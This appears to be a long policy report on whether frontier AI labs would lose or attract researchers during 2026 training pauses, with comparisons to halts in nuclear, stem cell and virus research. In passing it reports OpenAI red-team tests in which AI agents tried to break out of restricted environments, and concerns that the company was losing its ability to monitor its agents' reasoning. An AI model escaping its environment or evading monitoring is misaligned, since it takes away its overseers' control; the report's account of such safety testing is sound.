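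Anthropic's delay to pre-training is the longest of these stoppages and the only one still under way in early December. Dario Amodei announced it on 30 November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He said that no incident prompted it and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment before training its next generation of models. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

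Even this delay covers only part of the work. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also kept releasing models it had already trained, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it has paused the general release of some newer ones. Some of its researchers therefore face both a delay to the next model and a blocked release like the one that frustrated the LaMDA team at Google.

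Outsiders cannot check the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pre-training starts. It still accepts that the company moved something, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its 26 October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pre-training some models and planned to spend those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another commenter thought someone inside would expose such a deception. If the pause did come at a convenient point, Anthropic's researchers gave up little by staying, so their staying would be weak evidence of what they would do in a real halt.

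### What leaders told staff

Sam Altman told employees at a company-wide meeting in the second week of September, between OpenAI's two pauses, that OpenAI might slow its development, perhaps together with several other labs, and that some labs might refuse. *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff* (Ghaffary and Metz) cites people familiar with the meeting, and OpenAI declined to comment. The article mentions no promises about jobs, pay or shares.

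His remarks mattered more to a capabilities researcher than the two-week pause, because they suggested that slower work might last and that other leading labs might slow down too, so moving to one of them would be less of a way to avoid it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the same case in public. On 6 September he called for extreme caution and wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs shared safety standards. On 22 November he proposed that developers agree on a common capability limit and stay below it until they could monitor their models better, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). OpenAI's researchers heard the argument for slowing down from their own chief scientist as well as from executives and outside critics. People tend to accept decisions more readily from someone whose technical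 judgement they respect, though nobody has published a survey of how OpenAI's staff reacted.

When OpenAI announced the September pause, it also said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed and new problems appeared. This gave staff a realistic idea of what to expect, but meant they could not treat the stoppage as a one-off.

Amodei had already argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that companies must increase model capabilities more slowly. In the November essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", and added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. His message to researchers who wanted to build larger models was that they would still get to do so at Anthropic, but later.

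His test for ending the delay was vague, because Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Researchers can guess that pre-training will start in January, but they have no measurable target to check that guess against.

Ghaffary and Metz linked the anxiety inside the labs in September to employees' public warnings about the dangers of advanced AI, and did not mention frustration over paused work. This fits an Anthropic employee's earlier prediction that the danger that prompted a pause would cause more stress than the pause itself.

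### What people worked on instead

According to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), OpenAI shifted resources towards safety during the August pause. In September it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, while its researchers supplied code and hints to guide the tests. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training. This kind of work probably suits some capabilities researchers well, since it is technically hard and uses the newest models.

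Anthropic has published more detail about its transfers. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards by the end of November, mostly from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running finished models). More than 100 others were following, including some senior technical leaders. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) described their transfer as still under way on 3 December.

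These numbers may include some of the 150 engineers Anthropic moved in the summer. One hundred people are about 2% of the company, but they could be a much larger share of the few teams that train frontier models. Anthropic has not said how many people volunteered or whether they will return to their old teams.

Some of the new work is close enough to the old that pre-training specialists can do it with the skills they already have. Mathur reports that Anthropic is improving its reinforcement learning environments and pre-training data to make models better aligned, and checking new algorithms for safety before it uses them in training. Moving to such work is much easier to accept than the Meta engineer's forced move to labelling data, and it reduces the risk that researchers' skills go out of date.

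Anthropic is also trying out a rule that affects people who stay in capabilities research. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model to help make later ones more capable. Its capabilities researchers will have to work with an older assistant during that time, which is inconvenient but gives them little reason to resign.

### Who left and who arrived

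The known moves between July and November involve few capabilities researchers.

| Person | Role | Move | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lilian Weng | Research leader | Thinking Machines to OpenAI, July | Stress and illness in her old job |
| Barret Zoph | Research leader | OpenAI to Google, August | None known |
| Luke Metz | Researcher | OpenAI to Meta, August | None known |
| Brad Lightcap | Former chief operating officer | Left OpenAI, August | To start a company |
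| Jacob Coxon | Researcher | Left Anthropic, September | Dangers of the AI race |
| Brian McCarthy and Ismail Elmas | Staff of the coding company Cursor | Cursor to OpenAI, from September | None known |
| Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang | Safety researchers | Dismissed by OpenAI, about 1 October | "Breach of trust", according to OpenAI |
| Graham Seamans | Head of sales at xAI | xAI to OpenAI, October | To work on cybersecurity |

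In early September, after the first pause, Infobae's *Cómo el temor a una IA fuera de control* (2026) reviewed several years of departures from OpenAI. It attributed them to disputes over safety, cancelled projects, health problems, new opportunities and personal decisions, and did not describe any as a response to the pause. Lightcap, the most senior person to leave in August, had moved in April from running daily operations to special projects, and expressed confidence in OpenAI when he left.

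Staff who publicly linked their departure to the pace of AI development said the labs were going too fast. Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives", and Ghaffary and Metz wrote that several safety staff had resigned from major labs in recent months. The dismissals at OpenAI concerned a different dispute. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

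OpenAI kept hiring through both pauses. Several recruits came from the AI businesses of SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's xAI and bought Cursor in August. Arroyo (2026), in *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*, also names two recruits from SpaceX's AI computing team, Uday Ruddarraju and Brent Mayo, but does not say when they moved. They may have done so before the pauses.

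These hires show that a lab can pause training and still attract people who sell its products. They are weaker evidence about capabilities researchers, whose work a halt affects much more. The best-known research recruits of the year, Noam Shazeer and Weng at OpenAI and John Jumper at Anthropic, had all announced their moves before the pauses.

The table leaves people out. Reporters follow well-known researchers and executives, so an engineer with three years' experience can leave a pre-training team without any coverage. SignalFire's and Zeki's counts would include more of these departures, but neither company has published figures for the autumn. The press record supports only the conclusion that no large or organised group of capabilities researchers left during the pauses. Reporters would almost certainly have noticed a group departure, as they did when the Thinking Machines co-founders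 resigned.

### Luke Metz's move to Meta

Luke Metz's departure looks the most like talent flight. Six days after OpenAI announced its first pause, Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that Metz had joined Meta's AI group and would start that week under Alexandr Wang. Meta had released several new models in the preceding months, and Fried described the hire as part of a spree that began with the Scale AI deal.

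He could have known about the pause before the public did, so the six days do not rule it out as a cause. But Fried's article does not mention the pause and gives no reason for his move. He had also already resigned from Thinking Machines, which had not halted training, and someone who has changed employers three times in about two years may well do so again without a pause.

Barret Zoph, who had also left OpenAI for Thinking Machines and returned, left again the same month for Google. Both men may have wanted to escape a pause, since neither Google nor Meta had announced a similar one. But Google and Meta are also among the few employers able to match OpenAI's pay, so researchers leaving for money or a better position would often go there too. Two departures are too few to tell these explanations apart.

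### Whether rivals recruited on the pauses

There is no public evidence that a rival used the pauses to recruit researchers from OpenAI or Anthropic. This is only weak evidence that none did, because recruiters approach researchers in private messages and calls.

A public recruiting campaign would have been awkward for some rivals. Musk had endorsed Amodei's September call for a slower pace, so xAI could hardly advertise that it would never slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic could not easily use each other's pauses either, since both had paused and were arguing for restraint. A few hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become.

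### Why staff had little reason to leave

The researcher in the earlier example would give up $400,000 a year to do frontier work, and moving would cost her $500,000. An 11-day pause would cost her about $12,000, and Anthropic's six-week delay about $46,000, or half that if she could still run small experiments. She would stay in each case because moving would cost more. If most researchers are like her, it is not surprising that nobody is known to have left over the pauses, even if many would leave over a two-year halt.

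Repeated pauses would not change her decision much. OpenAI's pauses in August and September lasted about 25 days in total. If she expected to lose that much time every three months, she would lose about 100 days a year, worth $110,000 to her, and moving would take more than four years to pay off. Frequent short pauses would bother her far less than a single long one, provided training resumed each time.

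The labs also kept moving quickly despite the pauses. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Researchers there had little reason to think they were falling behind, unlike Google's staff that summer.

The prospect of a share listing gave staff at Anthropic and OpenAI another reason to wait. At Anthropic, this reason lasted until the company's shares began trading on 19 November. At OpenAI, a listing was still possible.

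Anthropic's share price rose when the company announced its delay, whereas the earlier example assumed a fall. The shares gained 15.9% on 30 November and closed at $106.45. An employee with $400,000 in unvested shares that morning would have forfeited about $64,000 more by leaving at the end of the day.

The rise is weak evidence of how investors would treat a longer halt. Tech Trenches notes that MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global share indexes at that day's close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy. Investors had also been able to read about the delay in the prospectus since October. The six-week delay may have been too short to worry them, while one without an end date could reduce the revenue they expect.

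Researchers who wanted to leave over the pauses may not have left yet. Interviews, offers and notice periods take time, and someone who expects training to restart in January can wait to see whether it does, much as De Freitas and Shazeer waited at Google. If Anthropic extends its delay in January, any resignations it causes might not become public until well into 2027.

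## What researchers did when other fields halted work

The 2026 pauses were too short to show what researchers do during a long halt, but halts in other fields have lasted years. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, restricted federal money for embryonic stem cell research in 2001, and paused funding for some virus experiments in 2014. The government made all three decisions, whereas a frontier lab would be choosing to stop its own work. Most of the scientists also worked for universities or government laboratories, so they had no shares in their employer that could lose value.

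### Weapons designers after the last nuclear test

For nearly fifty years, American weapons scientists checked their designs with nuclear tests. After the last one, in September 1992, the design laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore had to vouch for existing weapons without such tests. Congress worried that the country would lose the people able to do this, and in 1996 it ordered a study by the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), known as the Chiles Commission after its chairman, Admiral H. G. Chiles. The commission met more than 1,000 weapons staff in focus groups and surveyed 10,700, of whom just over half replied.

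The Commission's main worry about staff was age. More than 34% of the weapons workforce was over 50, compared with just over 20% of scientists and engineers nationally. Among nuclear designers at the two laboratories, more than 60% were between 50 and 65, and new designers needed at least five years of working with experienced ones to become fully capable. The Commission's list of twelve problems did not include an exodus to rival employers.

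The workforce had aged because managers cut hiring and paid older staff to retire early. Between 1993 and 1996, Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers into its weapons divisions while more than 400 left them. About 250 of those who left the divisions also left the laboratory, and the rest presumably moved to other divisions.

The end of nuclear testing was only partly responsible for these departures. The Cold War had just ended, the Defense Department wanted no new weapon designs, and the workforce had been shrinking since the late 1980s, so many of these people would have left even if testing had continued.

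Morale suffered mainly from uncertainty. Staff told the Commission that they doubted the government's long-term commitment to nuclear weapons and feared more job cuts and whole sites closing. In the survey, job security consistently ranked among the three things that mattered most to them, along with challenging work and benefits. The Commission thought these doubts gave the field the image of a "sunset industry", which made it harder to keep and recruit talented people.

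The laboratories had largely stopped recruiting for years, so many engineering and computing students no longer knew they existed. Students who knew of them did not expect challenging design work. The laboratories also faced a tight job market. Starting salaries for computer science graduates rose 12% in 1998, while the Department of Energy limited what its contractors could pay. RAND, a policy research organisation, also reports that private companies sometimes pursue the same people as the nuclear weapons agencies and offer them more money.

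### New work in place of the tests

The government replaced testing with the Stockpile Stewardship programme, which it planned to fund at about $4.5 billion a year for ten years. Designers studied how materials inside a weapon change with age, ran experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion, and simulated explosions on powerful computers. They still worked on difficult physics, but they now maintained existing weapons instead of creating new ones.

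The programme could not fully replace the role of tests in designers' careers, which had been to show young designers whether their predictions were right. Without tests, the two laboratories had to check each other's calculations, but the Commission found that they still had trouble sharing information. Los Alamos also started a course in 1996 to pass on design knowledge, but nobody had yet measured how well it worked.

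Reports differ on how well the laboratories kept their staff. In 1999 the Commission described the workforce as dedicated and talented, and thought that the programme needed help soon but was not in crisis. The Panel to Assess the Reliability, Safety, and Security of the United States Nuclear Stockpile (2001) reported "deep morale and personnel problems". In *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2005), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, called the weapons sites' recruitment and retention strategies "generally effective", but also found that about 37% of the 10,200 staff with critical skills were older than 51.

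Thirteen years after the last test, the United States still had a large but ageing expert workforce. The new work probably helped retain designers, but no comparable group went without it, so nobody can tell how many stayed because of it.

### Stem cell scientists under the funding limits

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, and scientists first isolated human ones in 1998. Isolating them usually destroys an embryo, so on 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on cell lines (self-renewing laboratory cultures) that already existed. He said more than 60 lines would qualify, but five years later scientists could use only 21. The limits did not apply to private or state money, so this was a halt only for researchers who depended on federal grants, as most American academic biologists did.

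One prominent scientist, Roger Pedersen, left the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for Britain at about the time of the announcement. He had decided to leave before the announcement and cited political uncertainty about his research.

To find out whether others might follow, Aaron Levine, then a doctoral student at Princeton, sent a survey to 1,033 American stem cell scientists in autumn 2005 and received 365 usable replies (Levine 2006, *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*). For comparison, he sent a similar survey to 3,751 biomedical scientists in less controversial fields and received 1,029.

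Levine published the results on job offers in *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006), and California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes the main ones. Heads of stem cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as other laboratory heads to have received a job offer in the previous year, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. About 12% had offers from both home and abroad. They were 7.5 times as likely as other laboratory heads to have both, which implies a figure of under 2% for the others.

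A reader commenting on the California Stem Cell Report article objected that stem cell scientists may have received more offers simply because their field was fashionable. The objection is fair, since employers can make offers to scientists who don't want to leave.

Levine also found that about 34% of stem cell laboratory heads said they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years to continue stem cell work elsewhere. Among other laboratory heads, 21% expected to leave theirs. If everyone had followed through, three or four more of every 100 laboratory heads would have left each year in stem cell research than in other fields. Junior researchers showed no such gap, because most were approaching the end of a temporary post. About 73% of those in stem cell research expected to move, compared with 79% in other fields.

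The survey does not isolate the effect of the federal limits, because they applied to stem cell scientists in every state. But state laws varied, so Levine could compare states. Stem cell laboratory heads in states that restricted the research rated their likelihood of leaving 1.1 points higher on a ten-point scale than he would otherwise have expected, allowing for age, tenure and other differences between states. This is better evidence that restrictions made people want to leave, because any effect of the field's popularity should appear in every state.

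Levine's survey could overstate departures, because scientists who were thinking of moving may have been more likely to answer, and people often stay despite saying they are likely to go. It could also understate them, because Levine surveyed only scientists still working in the United States four years after the limits began and so missed anyone who, like Pedersen, had already left.

### Moving within the country, or staying put

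In November 2004, California voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research over ten years, which gave stem cell scientists a reason to stay in the United States. About 34% of the job offers that stem cell scientists reported were in California, compared with 11% of those reported by the other scientists. Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem-cell gold rush* quotes Levine as saying that California had helped to keep scientists from moving abroad and that most would rather stay in the country.

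The offers came before the new state institute awarded its first grants, which lawsuits delayed until 2006. Employers and scientists may have been acting on the promise of funding, but California had also attracted leading stem cell researchers before the vote. Capitol Weekly reported that the University of Michigan's stem cell centre lost several researchers after the state restricted their work.

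Other scientists stayed where they were and found other funding. UCSF's stem cell institute raised $16 million from Ray Dolby, the audio inventor, and $5 million from Andy Grove, a co-founder of Intel. It had to set up separate facilities, because researchers generally could not do the restricted work in buildings or with equipment that federal grants had paid for.

In a preliminary draft of *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2010) estimated that American research on human embryonic stem cells after the limits was 35% to 40% below what it would otherwise have been. They counted later papers, from America and elsewhere, that cited 17 early papers in the field. As a benchmark they used papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off that also had its breakthrough in 1998. Most of the loss came between 2001 and 2003, and by 2004 researchers at the leading universities had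 almost caught up.

The published version, *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012), attributed the recovery to those universities and to Americans working with foreign partners. A paper count doesn't measure how many people moved, but many evidently continued the work without leaving.

### Virologists and the gain-of-function pause

In 2014, accidents involving anthrax, smallpox and bird flu at American government laboratories came to light. On 17 October the government paused funding for "gain-of-function" experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more easily spread through the air between mammals. It also called on researchers with existing federal grants to stop such experiments, according to *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis commissioned by the National Institutes of Health.

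The pause had no end date and was to last until the government completed a review and adopted a new policy, which took until 2017. It applied to every federal agency, so a virologist could not ask a different one for money. However, agency heads could exempt research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security", according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

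Much less is on record about what the virologists did. Ping et al. (2015), in *Development of high-yield influenza A virus vaccine viruses*, noted that their team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had finished all its experiments before the pause began, so a laboratory could continue to publish for a while on work it had already done. Some specialists spent time during the pause studying the research instead of doing it, including Ritterson and Casagrande, whose firm assessed the risks and benefits of the experiments for the government's review (*Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, 2017).

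Accounts of the pause mostly discuss which experiments were too dangerous and who should decide. They contain no reliable count of virologists who moved abroad, changed subject or lost junior staff. This doesn't show that nobody left, because few reporters follow virologists' careers.

### What carries over to an AI lab

The table compares these halts with a unilateral halt at a frontier lab.

| Who was affected | Could they do the work elsewhere? | Pay elsewhere | Substitute work | Length |
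|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons designers | Almost nowhere | Often higher in private industry, but for different work | Simulations, experiments and care of old weapons | Open-ended from 1992 |
| Stem cell scientists | Yes, abroad or with state or private money | No good figures | Adult and animal stem cells, approved human lines | About seven and a half years |
| Virologists | Yes, without American government funding | No good figures | Other research on viruses | About three years |
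| Researchers at a halted AI lab | Yes, at a rival, often in the same city | Up to millions of dollars a year more | Safety research, products, smaller experiments | Unknown |

The nuclear case is weak evidence about whether AI researchers would join a rival, because Los Alamos and Livermore stopped testing together and secrecy laws closed foreign weapons programmes to their staff. It is closer to a coordinated halt, which would leave researchers no other lab to join. Even so, the laboratories had trouble attracting new people. An AI lab that halted for several years might face the same problem, since few ambitious graduates would go there to learn how to train frontier models. A six-month halt would hardly be long enough for this to matter.

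The nuclear staff's complaints about uncertainty probably do apply to AI labs. The staff had interesting new work and the government said it needed them, but they doubted that its support would last. A lab that moved its capabilities researchers to other projects, as Anthropic did in 2026, would also need to convince them that those projects would continue.

Stem cell research is a closer parallel because the scientists could do the restricted work elsewhere. But they could also keep their jobs and continue it with other funding, and many at the leading universities did. At a halted AI lab, the employer has stopped the work, so a researcher determined to train a larger model would have to leave.

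Changing employers would also be easier for AI researchers. A stem cell scientist who took a job in Britain or California had to move house and rebuild a laboratory, while someone at OpenAI could join Anthropic without leaving San Francisco. Levine found that laboratory heads with tenure, a permanent academic post, were less likely to plan a move. The nearest equivalent for AI researchers is unvested equity. A halt could reduce the value of that equity, whereas Bush's funding limits did not take away anyone's tenure.

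The stem cell scientists also cared about more than salary. When Levine asked what would influence a move, they rated the strength of the collaborator network and the quality of the facilities highest, and 37% of laboratory heads chose collaborators as the most important factor. For an AI researcher, the equivalents are talented colleagues and computing power, and a rival lab could offer both.

If several American labs halted together, the remaining job offers would come mostly from abroad. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that stem cell scientists preferred countries with permissive rules, but that among those in the United States, China appealed mostly to people of Chinese origin. AI researchers in America might be similarly reluctant to move to a Chinese lab, though many come from China and would find the move easier.

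## Whether a halt would keep and attract safety-minded staff

A lab that keeps training frontier models loses people too. Some researchers have resigned because they thought their employer was moving too fast or neglecting safety. A halt might have kept some of them and attracted others who share their concerns. The third premise is that these gains would not make up for the researchers a halt drove away.

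### Resignations over safety

In probably the most damaging departure of this kind, Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year. Amodei has since said that the group expected larger models to keep improving, thought that making them safe would take work beyond making them larger, and wanted to do that work under leaders it trusted. OpenAI lost senior researchers and gained one of its main competitors. A halt probably wouldn't have kept the founders, though, since they wanted to train larger models themselves.

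A halt that moved people and computing power to safety work would have met much of Jan Leike's objection to OpenAI's priorities. Leike co-led the company's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and resigned in May 2024. According to Infobae, he said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for some time about the company's main priorities, and that safety had come second to "shiny products". Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, left the same month without publicly blaming a dispute over safety. OpenAI then dissolved the team and spread its members across other groups, while Leike joined Anthropic.

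Daniel Kokotajlo also left OpenAI in 2024. In *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT*, Barrabi (2024) quotes his complaint that OpenAI and others had "bought into the 'move fast and break things' approach", the software industry's habit of releasing products quickly and repairing the damage later. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published a letter about the dangers of AI. According to The Spokesman-Review, they called on companies to be more transparent and open to criticism. A lab could do both without halting frontier training.

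Jacob Coxon, who worked on pre-training, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff did understand the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had left before any of his equity vested, so he had nothing more to gain from a higher valuation.

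Coxon resigned about a week after Anthropic announced that it had paused its higher-risk training environments, so that limited pause did not keep him. Infobae reports that he wanted the labs to coordinate more closely and raised the possibility of temporarily stopping work on the most powerful models. If Anthropic had halted alone, he would no longer have been helping to build such models, but the race he objected to would have continued. Anthropic lost a pre-training researcher, but not to a rival, since he said he was leaving the industry altogether.

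Other departures are harder to count as safety resignations. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic earlier in 2026, wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", not just from AI or bioweapons, according to Gizmodo. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left while the company was merging safety work more closely with research. Chloé Bakalar, who led OpenAI's work on AI ethics, had argued that a company should not rely on one person as its moral centre. Neither Heidecke nor Bakalar publicly accused OpenAI of neglecting safety.

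A researcher can also have more than one objection. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote after Coxon's resignation that he feared AI would "kill us all", as The Irish Times reported. He left a month later over Google's military contracts, which a halt to training would not have cancelled.

Coxon's and Sharma's resignations are a tiny share of all departures. At the 11% yearly attrition that SignalFire's older figures imply, a company of Anthropic's size would lose about 580 people a year. Others may have left quietly for similar reasons, but even twenty such resignations would be only about 3% of the total. Unless far more staff would otherwise resign over safety in future, halting would help Anthropic keep few extra people, and any gain in safety-minded staff would have to come mainly from recruiting.

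### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around 1 October 2026. All three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and were concerned about monitorability, which is how well people can follow what an AI agent is thinking, for example by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the outside group that examined the attack. According to The Indian Express (2026), he said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor its agents. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that the company thought he had leaked its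 intellectual property, which he denied. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, and the three fired researchers said he had removed sensitive details from what he shared.

OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It agreed with the researchers that keeping models monitorable would need an industry-wide commitment, and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. OpenAI did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

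The dispute could affect recruitment whoever is right. In a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the three wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang told those who remained that they "could be next". OpenAI was ending its 11-day pause at about the same time, so safety-minded people outside the company had reasons to think both better and worse of it. A halt is unlikely to attract them if they doubt that the lab will listen to them.

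### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading labs published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported it, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signers at launch, and Willison gives 1,324 a few days later.

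The signers wanted the United States government to back work with other countries on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, says the labs want a neutral body that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules.

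The signers wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They did not ask any company to slow down then, and nobody promised to stay at a lab that did. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many signers he had spoken to did not want a pause. The wording helped attract people who disagreed about how dangerous AI is. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants much stronger limits on AI, thought the signers had played down the danger, according to thezvi.

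People who signed the statement risked little. On launch day, 267 of the 1,134 signers were anonymous, according to the copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). The others were backing a statement that Amodei signed and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

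Signers expressed different views in their comments. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote that "we can't do this unless everyone does". Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the option to slow down, but thought the United States should avoid slowing down while competitors advanced. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Moore would presumably oppose a unilateral halt, and Hadfield might see no need for one. Their signatures don't show whether they would leave over a halt.

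### Other demands and a proposed pledge

After Coxon resigned, some employees went further than the July signers and asked their own employers to stop. Six people told the New York Times, in a story carried by The Irish Times, that AI workers were urging senior executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards. The report does not say how many workers did so or whether they wanted their lab to stop alone, but they are the people most likely to welcome a halt.

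Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon's resignation. The group aims to create stronger safeguards and to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin encouraged people considering resigning to also think about how they could use their leverage if they stayed. If a lab had made a conditional pause commitment, such a group could press it to keep its promise, as OpenAI's staff pressed the board to bring back Altman in 2023.

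Earlier in 2026, the forum post *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed that researchers stop work themselves. Each would promise to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab signed the same pledge. The post doesn't set K or N. A signer could keep the promise by taking a holiday or unpaid leave, or by coming to work but agreeing to work only on safety. The organisers would keep names secret until enough people had signed, and would publish only each lab's total, without naming the lab.

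| Action | What staff sought | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of June 2024 | More transparency and openness to criticism | AI companies |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Tools for slowing the whole frontier if necessary | The American government, with other countries |
| Requests to executives, September 2026 | A pause until proper safeguards exist | The employees' own companies |
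| Coalition of Concerned AI Staff | Stronger safeguards and kept promises | Staff, acting together |
| Conditional pledge (a proposal) | A stoppage of capabilities work for at least K months | The signers, once enough have signed |

The pledge resembles Granovetter's model of thresholds, except that nobody has to go first. Someone who would stop work only if 100 colleagues did so could sign at once, because the promise has no effect until the condition is met. The post's author argues that signing would be stronger evidence of concern than an open letter, since signers would be taking a real risk. They could lose their pay or jobs, and someone on an H-1B visa who lost a job would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. The proposal names seven labs, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, where signers might also face government scrutiny. With so many conditions, the pledge might never take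 effect.

Someone who has signed such a pledge could keep it without personal sacrifice by staying in their job at a lab that had already halted. If many capabilities researchers were willing to sign, that would suggest a halted lab could keep more of them than the argument assumes. The author proposed that others run a survey to find out, but no lab or outside group appears to have done so.

### Who has joined or stayed

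No researcher is publicly known to have joined or stayed at a lab because it halted training. Such a researcher would attract less attention than one who resigns with a warning about human extinction. People who stay usually have no need to announce it, and new recruits are more likely to praise their employer's work than its decision to halt training.

Paul Christiano's appointment at OpenAI in September 2026 is weak evidence that a halt attracts safety-minded staff. Christiano helped develop the method of training models on human feedback and had led AI safety work at the American government's standards institute. Ynet reports that he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety and security committee, and became an observer at the commercial company. He was appointed a few weeks after OpenAI's first pause, but Ynet does not connect the two, and the Hugging Face attack gave OpenAI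 reason to want stronger oversight whether or not it had paused. Christiano warned at the time that the whole industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risks enough. Even if the pause did persuade him to accept, his role is oversight, so he would not fill a gap in a research team.

Anthropic's hiring is some evidence that a reputation for caution attracts staff. Leike went there after leaving OpenAI, and engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic far more often than they moved back. But Anthropic was training frontier models and growing quickly in those years, so its recruits did not have to choose between safety and frontier work, whereas staff at a lab that halted would.

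Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who lead safety teams at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said but stayed at the company. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at over 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Marks wrote that developers carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Many safety researchers evidently think they can do more good inside a frontier lab than outside it. Some would welcome the extra time a unilateral halt would give them. Others might object because they would lose access to the newest models, which they need for their research, or because a less careful rival would take the lead.

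In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an unnamed OpenAI investor says that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. This is one person's opinion, but investors have little reason to invent a need for regulation. If the investor is right, some of the researchers who are hardest to replace care about safety, and a lab could lose them by refusing to slow down.

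### Whether safety-minded staff could fill the gaps

A safety researcher who joins a halted lab cannot easily replace someone who ran its largest training jobs. A lab that lost 20 pre-training specialists and hired 20 experts in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, would have as many researchers as before but would struggle to train its next model.

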